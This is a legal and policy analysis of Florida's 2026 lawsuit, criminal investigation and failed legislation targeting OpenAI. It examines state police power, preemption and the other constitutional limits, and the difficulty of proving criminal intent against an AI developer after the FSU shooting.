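# State action against frontier AI developers: Florida's cases against OpenAI and the limits of state authority

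## What US states can do to an AI developer, and what can stop them

US states write and enforce most of the laws that apply to an ordinary business, from food hygiene to fraud. Since 2025 several have used that authority on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Florida has pushed hardest in the courts. In 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In September he asked for an order that, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes on frontier models instead. Delaware and California attached safety conditions to OpenAI's corporate restructuring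 in 2025.

Most leading AI developers are based in California: OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View, and Meta in Menlo Park. People in every state use their products, so most of the people a dangerous model endangers live under state governments that have no say over the engineers who built it. Congress is the obvious body to act. It has passed narrow laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025 on intimate deepfakes, but no general AI safety statute. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, described Congress as stalled while the states went ahead. By September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In early December, after the midterm elections, Smith (2026) still treated a federal standard as a possibility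 in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* and expected the patchwork of state laws to survive.

### Where a state's power comes from

The Constitution gives the federal government specific powers, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. Lawyers call the states' share the "police power". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes it as the general power of governing, which includes regulating for public health, safety and welfare. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court relied on that power to uphold a compulsory vaccination law.

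A state legislature therefore needs no special grant of authority to regulate something new. States didn't need a constitutional amendment to license drivers, and they don't need one to regulate AI. The legal disputes are about whether a federal rule takes that power away.

### Four routes

A new statute is usually the slowest route and reaches the most companies. A legislature has to pass it and a governor has to sign it. The Associated Press report attributed the current, narrower bills to vetoes and other defeats of earlier, broader ones. But a statute can address risk before anyone is hurt, and it binds every company above its threshold, including careful ones. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three frontier laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident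 reporting. Illinois also requires an independent auditor to review whether a developer follows its own policies. Most state AI legislation addresses narrower subjects. A survey through May by the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) listed automated decision-making, companion chatbots, deepfakes and AI-enabled professional services.

An attorney general can sue much sooner, using laws that long predate chatbots. The attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and is elected in most states. The Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's general consumer protection law, applies to AI companies as well as used-car dealers. The old doctrine of public nuisance lets a court stop an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, typically something like blocking a road or polluting a river. The attorney general decides whether to file, and a judge, sometimes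 with a jury, decides who wins, often years later. These suits mostly concern past conduct, because the state has to prove that the company misled or harmed people.

Injunctions are the exception. A court can use one to order a defendant to change its future conduct, and a temporary injunction takes effect before the case is over. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that Uthmeier argues for one on the ground that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. If he succeeds, one trial judge will have imposed on one company, without a vote, the kind of forward-looking rule that a legislature normally writes. That makes injunctions attractive to a state that wants to act quickly, but it is also the main reason to be uneasy about them.

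Prosecutors can open a criminal investigation quickly, but a conviction is hard to win. They can subpoena documents and testimony long before they charge anyone, so an investigation can produce a lot of information even if no indictment follows. To convict, they must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant committed a crime already defined by statute, usually with a guilty state of mind, which is hard to show for a company whose software produced the words at issue. The case concerns only past conduct. A court can fine a convicted corporation but can jail only individuals, including executives.

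The last route, supervision of charities and corporations, is the least familiar. State attorneys general oversee charitable assets to ensure that money given for a public purpose is used for that purpose. For example, when a nonprofit hospital wants to sell itself to a for-profit chain, the attorney general will often review the deal and may demand that the buyer keep the emergency room open. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, incorporated in Delaware and run from California, so both states had a say when it reorganized its business. Neither had to prove that anyone had been harmed. Because the company wanted their assent, they could bargain for promises about its future conduct in months rather than years. But a state has this leverage only when a developer has a charity in its structure and needs something from that state as its supervisor. The route doesn't apply to Google and Meta, which are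 ordinary business corporations, and Florida lacks this leverage over OpenAI because it did not charter the company.

### The limits

Preemption is the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, and according to the Congressional Research Service primer, whether it applies depends on what Congress intended. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace state health and safety laws, though the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently.

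In *express preemption*, the simplest form, Congress states in a statute that it overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that a state therefore could not enforce its own guidelines on how airlines advertise fares. Congress could put a similar clause in an AI law. A House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed one lasting three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). President Trump's executive order of December 2025 claims broad authority to preempt state AI laws without waiting for Congress. The law firm Ropes & Gray considered the order's success far from certain in *Examining the landscape and limitations of the federal push* (2026). The White House has said that it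 would not go after state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, and Florida sued on consumer protection grounds.

*Field preemption* applies, even without an explicit clause, when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer Congress left the states no room to regulate. Even a state law that agrees with federal law is then invalid. In 1941, the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that required foreigners to register with the state and carry a card, because Congress had already created a complete registration system.

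It is less clear how much states can regulate near a field that federal law occupies. Federal law occupies nuclear safety, but in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that barred new nuclear plants until a state agency found that operators would have somewhere to put the spent fuel, because California's stated concern was economic. The Court has also been more willing to uphold state laws that apply to everyone. In 2015 it allowed state antitrust claims against natural gas pipelines, partly because the antitrust law was not aimed at gas companies. By that reasoning, FDUTPA should be harder to preempt than a statute written for frontier developers. Either would be fairly safe from a field preemption argument today, because Congress has not created a safety regime for frontier models that could occupy the field.

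*Conflict preemption* applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. In the Supreme Court's example, federal law bans the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state bans those with less than 8%. No seller could comply with both, so the federal ban would override the state's. Courts also set aside state laws that obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve, though some current justices distrust this looser test.

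*Complete preemption* is rarer and changes which court hears the case. Ordinary preemption is a defense that a company raises in whichever court the plaintiff chose. In *Beneficial National Bank v. Anderson* (2003), 26 taxpayers sued a national bank in an Alabama court for charging excessive interest and cited only state law. The Supreme Court held that the National Bank Act provided the only claim for excessive interest against a national bank. The suit was therefore federal in substance, and the bank could move it to federal court, a step called removal. (Sending a case back to state court is called remand.) The Court added that a federal defense, even a complete one, would not have been enough for removal. It had previously found complete preemption only under the labor relations statute and the employee benefits statute.

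This matters especially when the plaintiff is a state. A company sued by a private plaintiff can often move the case to federal court simply because the two sides are citizens of different states. A state is not a citizen of any state, so a company that a state sues under state law can't use this route and has few others.

The *dormant Commerce Clause* is a limit on the states that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It applies "even if Congress has taken no action", in the words of an explainer from the Minnesota House of Representatives, which makes it more useful to AI companies than preemption while Congress is idle. Courts are strictest with laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses. In 1951, the Supreme Court struck down a Madison, Wisconsin, ordinance that required all milk sold in the city to come from an approved pasteurization plant within five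 miles, because it was a barrier against outside dairies. A law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike faces the more lenient *Pike* test, named after a 1970 case. Under that test, as quoted in an article on state AI laws in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the law survives unless its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefit". Courts have not settled the separate question of how far the clause stops a state from controlling what a company does elsewhere.

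The *First Amendment* bars states, like the federal government, from restricting speech without a very good reason. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, holding that games are speech and that the state had not shown a close enough link between the games and harm. Fraud is not protected in this way, so a state can punish a seller who lies about a product. Litigants already dispute whether a chatbot's output is speech and, if so, whose. A widow who says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University has told a federal court that the amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

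*Section 230*, part of a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for content that others supply. If a diner posts a false and damaging review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the diner but not the website. The protection applies to suits by state attorneys general as well as private plaintiffs, because the section overrides inconsistent state law. It is doubtful that Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers, since the company's own model composes them.

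*Personal jurisdiction* is a court's power over a particular defendant. A company can be sued in its home state on any claim, but in other states only on claims connected to its own dealings there. In 2021, the Supreme Court held that Ford could be sued in Montana over a fatal crash there, even though it had first sold the car in Washington State, because it advertised, sold and serviced the same model in Montana. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to Floridians, so a Florida court can probably hear claims about what the product did to them. The court would have to consider Altman separately, because jurisdiction depends on each defendant's own contacts with the state. Jurisdiction over OpenAI also doesn't settle whether the judge may dictate how it trains models in San Francisco.

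### Timeline

- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
- October 2025: Delaware and California allow OpenAI's restructuring to proceed, on conditions.
- December 2025: President Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws on December 11. New York's governor signs the RAISE Act later in the month.
- June 1, 2026: Florida sues OpenAI and Altman. Uthmeier had by then widened an earlier probe of the company to take in possible criminal charges, according to Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.
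- July 2026: Florida's suit is now before Judge Aileen Cannon in the federal court at Fort Pierce, and the state is trying to get it back to Highlands County, as Breckenridge (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, reported. Illinois enacts SB 315 the same month.
- September 2026: A federal judge returns the suit to state court, a ruling that Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported on September 14.
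- September 28, 2026: Uthmeier asks for the temporary injunction. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) places the filing in the 10th Judicial Circuit Court in Highlands County.
- October 2026: OpenAI asks a federal court in Florida to dismiss three private suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

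## Florida's attempts to pass AI laws

Before Florida's attorney general took OpenAI to court, the state Senate twice passed a package of rules for AI companies, in March and April 2026. Governor Ron DeSantis had proposed the package as an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights". No more than two senators voted against it either time, but the House let both bills die without a floor vote. Republicans held the governorship and both chambers, so the dispute was mostly within one party.

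DeSantis had already broken with President Trump in 2025 over whether states should regulate AI. Senator Tom Leek, a Republican from Ormond Beach, filed the governor's plan as SB 482 on December 22, eleven days after Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on 'Real Perils' of AI, Data Centers* (2026) reports that DeSantis used his last state-of-the-state address in January to press for AI regulation. SB 482 was the main AI bill that session. A task force of the Florida Bar Business Law Section (2026) commented on ten others and tried to bring them into line with it.

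### What SB 482 would have required

The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), which committee staff wrote in February after the bill was substantially rewritten, describes the bill in detail. The bill opened with twelve rights, including a parent's right to control a child's use of AI and everyone's right to know whether they are talking to a machine. These rights had little legal effect, because Floridians could exercise them only "in accordance with existing law" and the bill specified that they created no new entitlements. The bill's legal force came from the duties that followed, most of which concerned children.

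Those duties applied to platforms offering "companion chatbots", which the bill defined as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personalized dialogue. It exempted customer service bots, internal business tools, most smart speakers, video game characters and theme park attractions. Whether ChatGPT met the definition is arguable. It remembers users and holds long personal conversations, and the exemption for research and productivity tools covered only chatbots with no other use. But OpenAI could have argued that ChatGPT mostly answers what people ask and doesn't ask about their emotions unprompted.

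A platform could not give a minor an account without a parent's consent. It also had to close existing accounts that lacked consent if it treated the user as a minor when targeting content or advertising. A consenting parent could limit the hours and days of use, block contact with other users and receive an alert if the child expressed a wish to harm themselves or anyone else. The parent could also obtain copies of every conversation, which is intrusive because a 16-year-old who asked a chatbot for advice about an abusive father could not have kept the exchange from him.

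Florida's bill required the platform to tell minors, at the start of a conversation and every hour after that, that the chatbot was not human and that they should take a break. It also required reasonable measures against "material harmful to minors", but Florida law defines that phrase by sexual content, so the rule did not cover encouragement of suicide or violence. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires reminders only every three hours but has stronger protections against self-harm. It requires operators to maintain a protocol against suicide content and to refer users at risk to crisis services, whereas Florida's bill relied on the alert to parents.

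Adults got less protection. Anyone who made a bot available to Floridians had to tell users, at the start and every hour, that they were not dealing with a person. AI companies could not sell or disclose users' personal information unless they first removed anything that could reasonably link it to a person or device. The staff analysis describes no limit on a company training its own models on its users' conversations.

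The rest of the package barred the commercial use of a person's AI-generated likeness without consent and kept government bodies from buying AI from companies tied to China, Russia and other "countries of concern". It also let parents opt their children out of AI tools at school.

The bill put the Department of Legal Affairs, which the attorney general runs, in charge of enforcement. The department could seek up to $50,000 per violation, five times the usual maximum under FDUTPA, plus punitive damages for a consistent pattern of knowing or reckless violations of the rules on minors. It could also give a company 45 days to fix a problem before taking action, unless the company ran a chatbot platform and had willfully disregarded a user's age. A minor could sue for up to $10,000. Under the bill, a platform that let a Florida minor open an account was doing business in the state and could be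 sued in its courts. The department requested $987,062 for enforcement, to pay for four more attorneys and two financial investigators.

Much of SB 482's section on minors follows Florida's 2024 social media law, including the size of the penalties and the 90 days users have to dispute an account closure. That law bars children under 14 from social media and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. A federal judge blocked it in June 2025, but in November an appeals court let the state enforce it while the appeal continued. The staff analysis of SB 482 listed federal supremacy and free speech as constitutional issues. A similar law for chatbots would probably have drawn the same kind of lawsuit.

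### Two votes in the Senate, none in the House

The bill faced little opposition in the Senate. It passed the Commerce and Tourism Committee 10–0 on January 21 and Appropriations 18–0 on February 18, according to the official bill history (Florida Senate, *CS/SB 482*, 2026). On March 4 the full Senate adopted two amendments and passed the bill 35–2. The two opponents, Erin Grall and Don Gaetz, were both Republicans (Caputo, *DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*, 2026).

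House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Miami Republican, told reporters on the day of the Senate vote that he would not bring up bills that had not already moved in his chamber. SB 482 reached the House on March 5 and died there on March 13, the last day of the regular session. Two House bills on the subject died in subcommittee the same day. One had been identical to Leek's original bill, and the other came from Christine Hunschofsky, now the House Democratic leader.

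DeSantis tried again on April 15, when he called a special session for April 28 to May 1 (AI Law Wiki, *Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026*, 2026). Senator Jason Brodeur filed the package as SB 2-D, and the Senate passed it 37–1 on the session's first day. Grall was now the only opponent (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026). The House sent the bill to its Information Technology Budget and Policy Subcommittee, where it died on April 29 (Florida Senate, *SB 2-D*, 2026).

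These defeats are weak evidence of the House's view of AI. Members never voted on either bill, and the two chambers were feuding so badly in March that they had hardly begun to negotiate a budget, the one thing they must pass each year. Perez was also a frequent critic of DeSantis. The Florida Channel's *4/28/26 Capitol Update Extended* (2026) reported that the House took up none of the governor's priority bills in the special session. The AI package may therefore have failed as much because DeSantis backed it as because of its content.

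Neither version became law. *AI Governance*, part of the Florida State University College of Law's review of the session, calls the SB 482 framework the session's most significant AI proposal. Florida has some narrower AI rules from earlier years. For example, a 2024 statute requires a disclaimer on political advertisements that use generative AI to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the aim is to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue.

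The House changed its position in November, when its leadership changed. The new speaker, Sam Garrison, called for urgency on AI in his first speech in the role. Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026), in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*, contrasted this with the chamber's two years of deferring to Washington. According to The Miami Focal's *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026), Garrison said that AI systems might soon improve themselves so fast that people could no longer understand or control them, and that many in the technology world expected this within a year or two. He announced a new committee on advanced technology and digital security, but no bill. The main obstacle in 2026 was the previous speaker's refusal to schedule the subject. The next regular session begins in March 2027.

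### The argument among Republicans

Perez argued that AI is a national matter. In March he said that "the White House's position on AI and the House's position on AI" were "on the same page". *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026) quotes him telling a television interviewer in April that nothing in Trump's executive order, or in the legislation then proposed in Congress, gave states a mandate to produce "50 different proposals on artificial intelligence". The administration had contacted Perez to discourage the bill. It targeted other states too. *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (Axios, 2026) reports that Republican legislators in several states held back on AI safety bills because they feared angering the White House.

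The argument about a mandate is legally weak because states don't need one. Deferring to the White House also makes little sense for this bill, which mainly concerned children, because the administration had said it would leave child protection to the states. Perez's worry about fifty sets of rules is a more serious policy objection, although the chatbot provisions show that different rules can be compatible. A company that reminded every user each hour would have satisfied both Florida's hourly requirement and California's requirement of a reminder every three hours. The main problem with differing state rules in a case like this is that companies may find it simplest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which would subject people in other states to rules made by legislators they had no vote in electing.

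Other conservatives opposed the substance of the proposed laws. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, appealed directly to the governor in *Governor DeSantis should champion AI innovation, not regulate it*. It credited Florida's growth to low taxes and light regulation, and asked why the state was drifting toward the habits of California, Colorado, Illinois and New York. It argued that the problem is people misusing AI, not the technology itself. This argument works well for fraud or deepfakes, where someone other than the developer has done wrong, but it is less convincing when a child forms an attachment to a product that works as designed. Leek repeatedly raised that case, and told the Senate that there was "an inherent evilness" in letting machines sustain a relationship that a user believes to be real.

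DeSantis made the constitutional argument that only Congress, not the president, could override state AI laws nationwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*. This is the standard view of preemption. He also made a political argument, calling a failure to regulate AI "a subsidy to Big Tech" and warning of "an age of darkness and deceit". Leek gave a practical reason for not waiting for Congress, saying in WPTV's *Not dead yet AI protections bill may return* that anyone with that plan had "better be prepared to wait a very long time".

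More surprisingly, Byron Donalds made much the same argument. He was a Florida congressman, Trump's choice to succeed DeSantis and the front-runner for the Republican nomination. On June 1, the day Florida sued OpenAI, he said that he disagreed with the president and wanted states to regulate AI. His reason was that Congress is too slow. "It's so difficult getting good policy through that place," he said, according to Latin Times' *Trump Says He Would Endorse Florida Congressman Byron Donalds*. Atterbury and Leonard (2026) reported in *Florida is now OpenAI's biggest problem in red America* that the pro-AI political committee Leading the Future was then planning to spend at least $5 million to help elect him. Three rivals for the nomination, Paul Renner, Jay Collins and James Fishback, also promised to be tough on AI.

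Polls gave Florida politicians a reason to support AI laws. In a University of North Florida survey released in March, 86% of the state's likely midterm voters supported specific regulations on AI, according to The Hill's *Florida GOP ramps up AI crackdown under DeSantis* (2026). The same voters split 48% to 48% on whether they supported AI, so many who support the technology also want it regulated. Republicans narrowly held the governorship in November.

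Attorney General James Uthmeier sided with DeSantis and, unlike the others, could act without the legislature's permission. "We're going to make them pay for hurting our kids," he said when he filed the suit.

### What the package left to the attorney general

Almost nothing in SB 482 concerned the development of frontier models. It did not require developers to test models before release, publish a safety framework, report dangerous incidents or allow outside audits. It set no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a two-person startup with a companion app would have faced the same rules as OpenAI. The bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence technology company" did cover businesses that develop AI, but their main duty would have been to keep users' personal information from other companies.

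The legislature was not considering frontier risk at the time. The background section of the February staff analysis classes ChatGPT with Siri as "narrow" AI that can do only what its makers programmed it to do, and describes superintelligence as "strictly theoretical". Nine months later, the speaker of the House told members that self-improving AI was "not science fiction".

SB 482 would have given Uthmeier consumer protection tools, but no power over how companies train models. Had it become law, he could have cited specific duties, such as obtaining parental consent, and sought up to $50,000 for each knowing or reckless violation. Without it, he had to argue that OpenAI's conduct was unfair or deceptive under FDUTPA, a general statute that does not mention chatbots. Atterbury and Leonard saw the lawsuit as parallel to the stalled bill because the suit would force OpenAI to obtain parental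 consent before collecting data from some of its youngest users. The complaint went further than the bill by faulting OpenAI for offering ChatGPT without adequate age verification. According to the staff analysis, the bill prescribed no method of checking ages.

The bill would not have helped with the 2025 Florida State University shooting, which prompted the criminal investigation. It was to take effect only in July 2026, and its alerts about users who talk of harming others covered children's accounts, while the suspect was 20.

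Neither version contained anything like the order Uthmeier requested in September against OpenAI's new models. OpenAI can fairly point out that legislators never debated such a power, in a year when they could not agree even on parental consent. The state can reasonably answer that the legislature wrote FDUTPA broadly to cover unforeseen practices, and that a bill that dies in a subcommittee does not narrow an existing law. Uthmeier also went back to the legislature earlier in September to propose criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots abet crimes, aimed at those with "practical control" over design, training and safety settings, according to WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026).

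## Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI and its proposal for criminal penalties

Uthmeier's September proposal grew out of a criminal investigation he opened in April 2026, a year after a mass shooting at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Shortly before noon on April 17, 2025, a gunman opened fire in and around the student union. He killed two men who worked on the campus and wounded six others before a university police officer shot him in the jaw. Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, pleaded not guilty (WUSF, 2025). He faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. His trial was scheduled for October 2026 but will now begin on June 8, 2027, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

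### The chat logs

WCTV, a Tallahassee television station, obtained Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT from the local state attorney, whose office is prosecuting him. WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim* summarizes them. On the morning of the shooting, Ikner wrote about his self-worth and expressed suicidal thoughts, then turned to firearms and media coverage of mass shootings. He also asked what had happened to other mass shooters and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT's replies appear to have been factual. The last reply came three minutes before the first shot and explained how to operate his gun, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026).

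Many of these questions are ordinary on their own. For example, a student who wants to avoid the lunch line might ask when the union is busy. The sequence is alarming, especially after talk of suicide, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI's staff or automated systems noticed it at the time. OpenAI told WPTV that it identified the account after learning of the attack in late April 2025 and then gave the information to law enforcement (*Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*).

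### The investigation

Uthmeier announced a civil inquiry on April 9, 2026, and a criminal one on April 21. The Office of Statewide Prosecution, a unit of his department, is running the criminal investigation. It handles crimes that span more than one of Florida's judicial circuits. The shooting happened in a single circuit, but a Florida statute treats certain crimes connected to the internet, including murder, as occurring in every circuit, so the office probably has jurisdiction.

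In its first subpoenas, the Florida Attorney General's Office asked mostly for policies and names. The office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, lists OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, on cooperating with police, and on reporting possible crimes. The request covered March 2024 to April 2026 and included the date of every change. Prosecutors also wanted organizational charts and lists of everyone working on ChatGPT on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting, along with the company's public statements about the attack. The published list does not include internal emails or safety test results, which would be better evidence of what executives knew. The request looks like a first step toward finding out whom to question.

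Later in April the office expanded the inquiry to include the killings of two University of South Florida doctoral students. The suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbors could hear a gunshot, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) reported that Uthmeier said in September he expected to send more subpoenas within about a week. He announced no charges against OpenAI or its employees.

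OpenAI denies responsibility. The NPR report *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (WYSU, 2026) quotes its spokesperson Kate Waters, who called the shooting a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources across the internet and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She also said that the company continues to cooperate with the authorities.

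### Why present law fits badly

Building a dangerous chatbot is not a crime in Florida, so prosecutors would have to connect OpenAI to the murders themselves. The attorney general's office points to the state's law on principals. That law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Principal in first degree*, lets the state punish anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime as if they had committed it, even if they were somewhere else. A getaway driver, for example, is guilty of the robbery. If the logs are accurate, it should not be hard to argue that ChatGPT's answers helped.

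The mental state is much harder to prove. Florida's standard jury instruction, which a defendant challenged unsuccessfully in *Orinthid Jabbar Hayes v. State of Florida* (2013), requires "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". The defendant must also have said or done something that was meant to bring about, encourage or assist the crime, and that did so. Knowing about a crime is therefore not enough. A hardware store clerk who sells a crowbar to a customer he believes is a burglar is not guilty of the burglary unless he wants it to happen. In one rape case, a Florida appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had given the instruction without evidence that the defendant intended another man's crime and had said or done something to incite it.

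This weakens Uthmeier's best-known argument. He said his prosecutors had told him they would be charging murder "if it was a person on the other end of that screen". To convict, they would have to prove that the person wanted people to die. Someone who answered the same questions without understanding the plan, or who understood it and didn't care, would not be a principal. Jurors could try to infer a person's intent from the conversation, but they have no accepted way to do that for a language model, because criminal law does not recognize software as having intentions.

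So prosecutors would have to find the intent among OpenAI's staff. American courts usually attribute to a corporation the acts and intentions of employees who were doing their jobs and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. Prosecutors have used this rule to charge companies over deaths. In 1999 Florida charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance company, with murder and manslaughter over a plane crash that killed 110 people, though the case ended in a no-contest plea to a hazardous waste charge. In 2020 the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment started. Neither case required proof that anyone at either company wanted people to die.

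Prosecutors would also have to connect those employees to what the model wrote. Florida's electronic transactions law lets a program form a contract on its owner's behalf, but it does not give the program a criminal intent that could be attributed to the owner. A prosecutor could instead treat ChatGPT's answers as the result of decisions by the people who trained it and set its safety rules. But those decisions applied to all users, and nothing public suggests that any of the people who made them had heard of Ikner. In a 1987 case against a bank, a federal appeals court let jurors combine what different employees knew, but combining employees' knowledge here would not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a person killed.

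Uthmeier seems to see the difficulty. He told reporters that the case was uncharted territory and that he was not sure OpenAI was criminally liable. He also said that people should be held accountable if they knew that "this type of dangerous behavior might take place" and carried on for profit, which lawyers would call recklessness. Recklessness doesn't satisfy the law on principals, but it resembles the gross disregard for human life that Florida requires for manslaughter by culpable negligence, so manslaughter may be the more realistic charge. The state would still have to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused the deaths, and a gunman's own decision to shoot is the kind of intervening act that often defeats such a claim.

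Evidence of OpenAI's knowledge might be stronger in a case like the February 2026 attack in British Columbia. The person accused of killing eight people there had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT, and OpenAI had banned the account months before the attack. WYSU, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's systems flagged the account's posts and that alarmed employees considered alerting law enforcement, but the company decided not to. If Florida's subpoenas produced similar evidence about Ikner, a charge based on recklessness would be far more plausible. A charge of aiding murder would still fail without proof that someone at OpenAI wanted the attack to happen.

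### The September proposal

Uthmeier announced his proposal on September 8 with Mark Glass, the commissioner of the Florida Department of Law Enforcement. It would be a new use of criminal law against AI in Florida because it would punish the business that supplied the AI tool. In March, the state made it a second-degree felony to create child sexual abuse material with AI, but that law punishes the user.

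The proposal would apply to businesses that own, control or distribute an AI system, but it is unclear whether distribution alone is enough. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* describes companies that own, control, distribute *and* profit from a system, and counts offering it to Florida users as a form of practical control. If distribution alone is enough, the law could cover an app store or a website that hosts free models, even if it does not control how they behave. FOX 13 reported that the proposal might also reach social media companies whose use of AI results in crimes.

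A company would be liable when its system "participates" in a crime. Uthmeier has also used the phrase "aid or abet", which suggests the existing law on principals, but he has not said whether that law's intent requirement would apply. The Capitolist noted that his office did not specify what level of knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove. He also has not announced any defenses, such as one for a company that took reasonable precautions.

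The penalties Uthmeier has in mind are heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and possibly a suspension of the company's business in Florida. A monitor is an outsider who checks that a convicted company changes its practices, so a conviction could affect for years how a developer trains and tests its models. A suspension could cut off every Floridian who uses the product, including those who depend on it for work.

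Perry (2026) reported in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* that the legislation had not yet been drafted, and later news coverage has not mentioned a filed bill. Even if the legislature passes one in 2027, the state could not apply it to the Florida State shooting, because the US Constitution forbids punishing conduct that was not a crime when it occurred.

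### A burglary planned with a chatbot

Suppose a man wants to burgle a jewelry store. He asks a chatbot when the street is quietest, how store alarms usually work and what sentence a first-time burglar gets. It answers all three. He breaks in that weekend and the police catch him.

Under current law he is guilty of burglary and the chatbot's developer almost certainly is not, because nobody at the company wanted the store burgled. The answer would be the same if he had told the chatbot his plan, and probably even if an employee had read the conversation beforehand and ignored it. The company would then have known about the burglary without intending it, and people in Florida generally have no duty to report a crime that someone else is planning.

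Under the proposal, the developer's guilt would depend on how the legislature defined participation. If giving useful answers were enough, the developer would be guilty in every version of the story, even the first, where it had no more warning than a librarian would. A court could fine it and make it compensate the jeweler. If the law required clear signs of a crime in the conversation, the developer could not be guilty until the man described his plan. If the law required someone at the company to know, the developer would be guilty only in the version where the employee read the conversation and did nothing.

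### The dispute over criminal liability

One argument for the proposal is that the law can punish a person who advises a criminal, but if software gives the same advice, there may be no one to punish except the criminal, however badly the developer behaved. Uthmeier argues that companies control these systems and profit from them, and that AI "is not a silent tool" because it answers questions and walks people through a plan. A rich company may also treat civil damages as a cost of doing business, whereas a conviction harms its reputation and can place it under a monitor.

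There is some precedent for punishing companies without proof of intent. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rats had contaminated food in a company warehouse. The government did not have to prove that he meant to break the law, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. But his fine was only $250. Courts are more reluctant to drop the intent requirement when the penalty is severe, as suspending a company's business in a state of more than 20 million people would be.

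OpenAI's main objection is that it did not know what the gunman planned. In a civil suit over the shooting, it argued that it could not have known and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) treats whether there is a duty to identify likely misuse as one of the core unsettled issues. Uthmeier replies that Ikner's questions should at least have raised a red flag, so that police could judge the threat themselves. This is a reasonable criticism of OpenAI's monitoring, because the whole conversation passes through the company's systems and software can look for patterns in it, but careless monitoring falls far short of aiding a murder.

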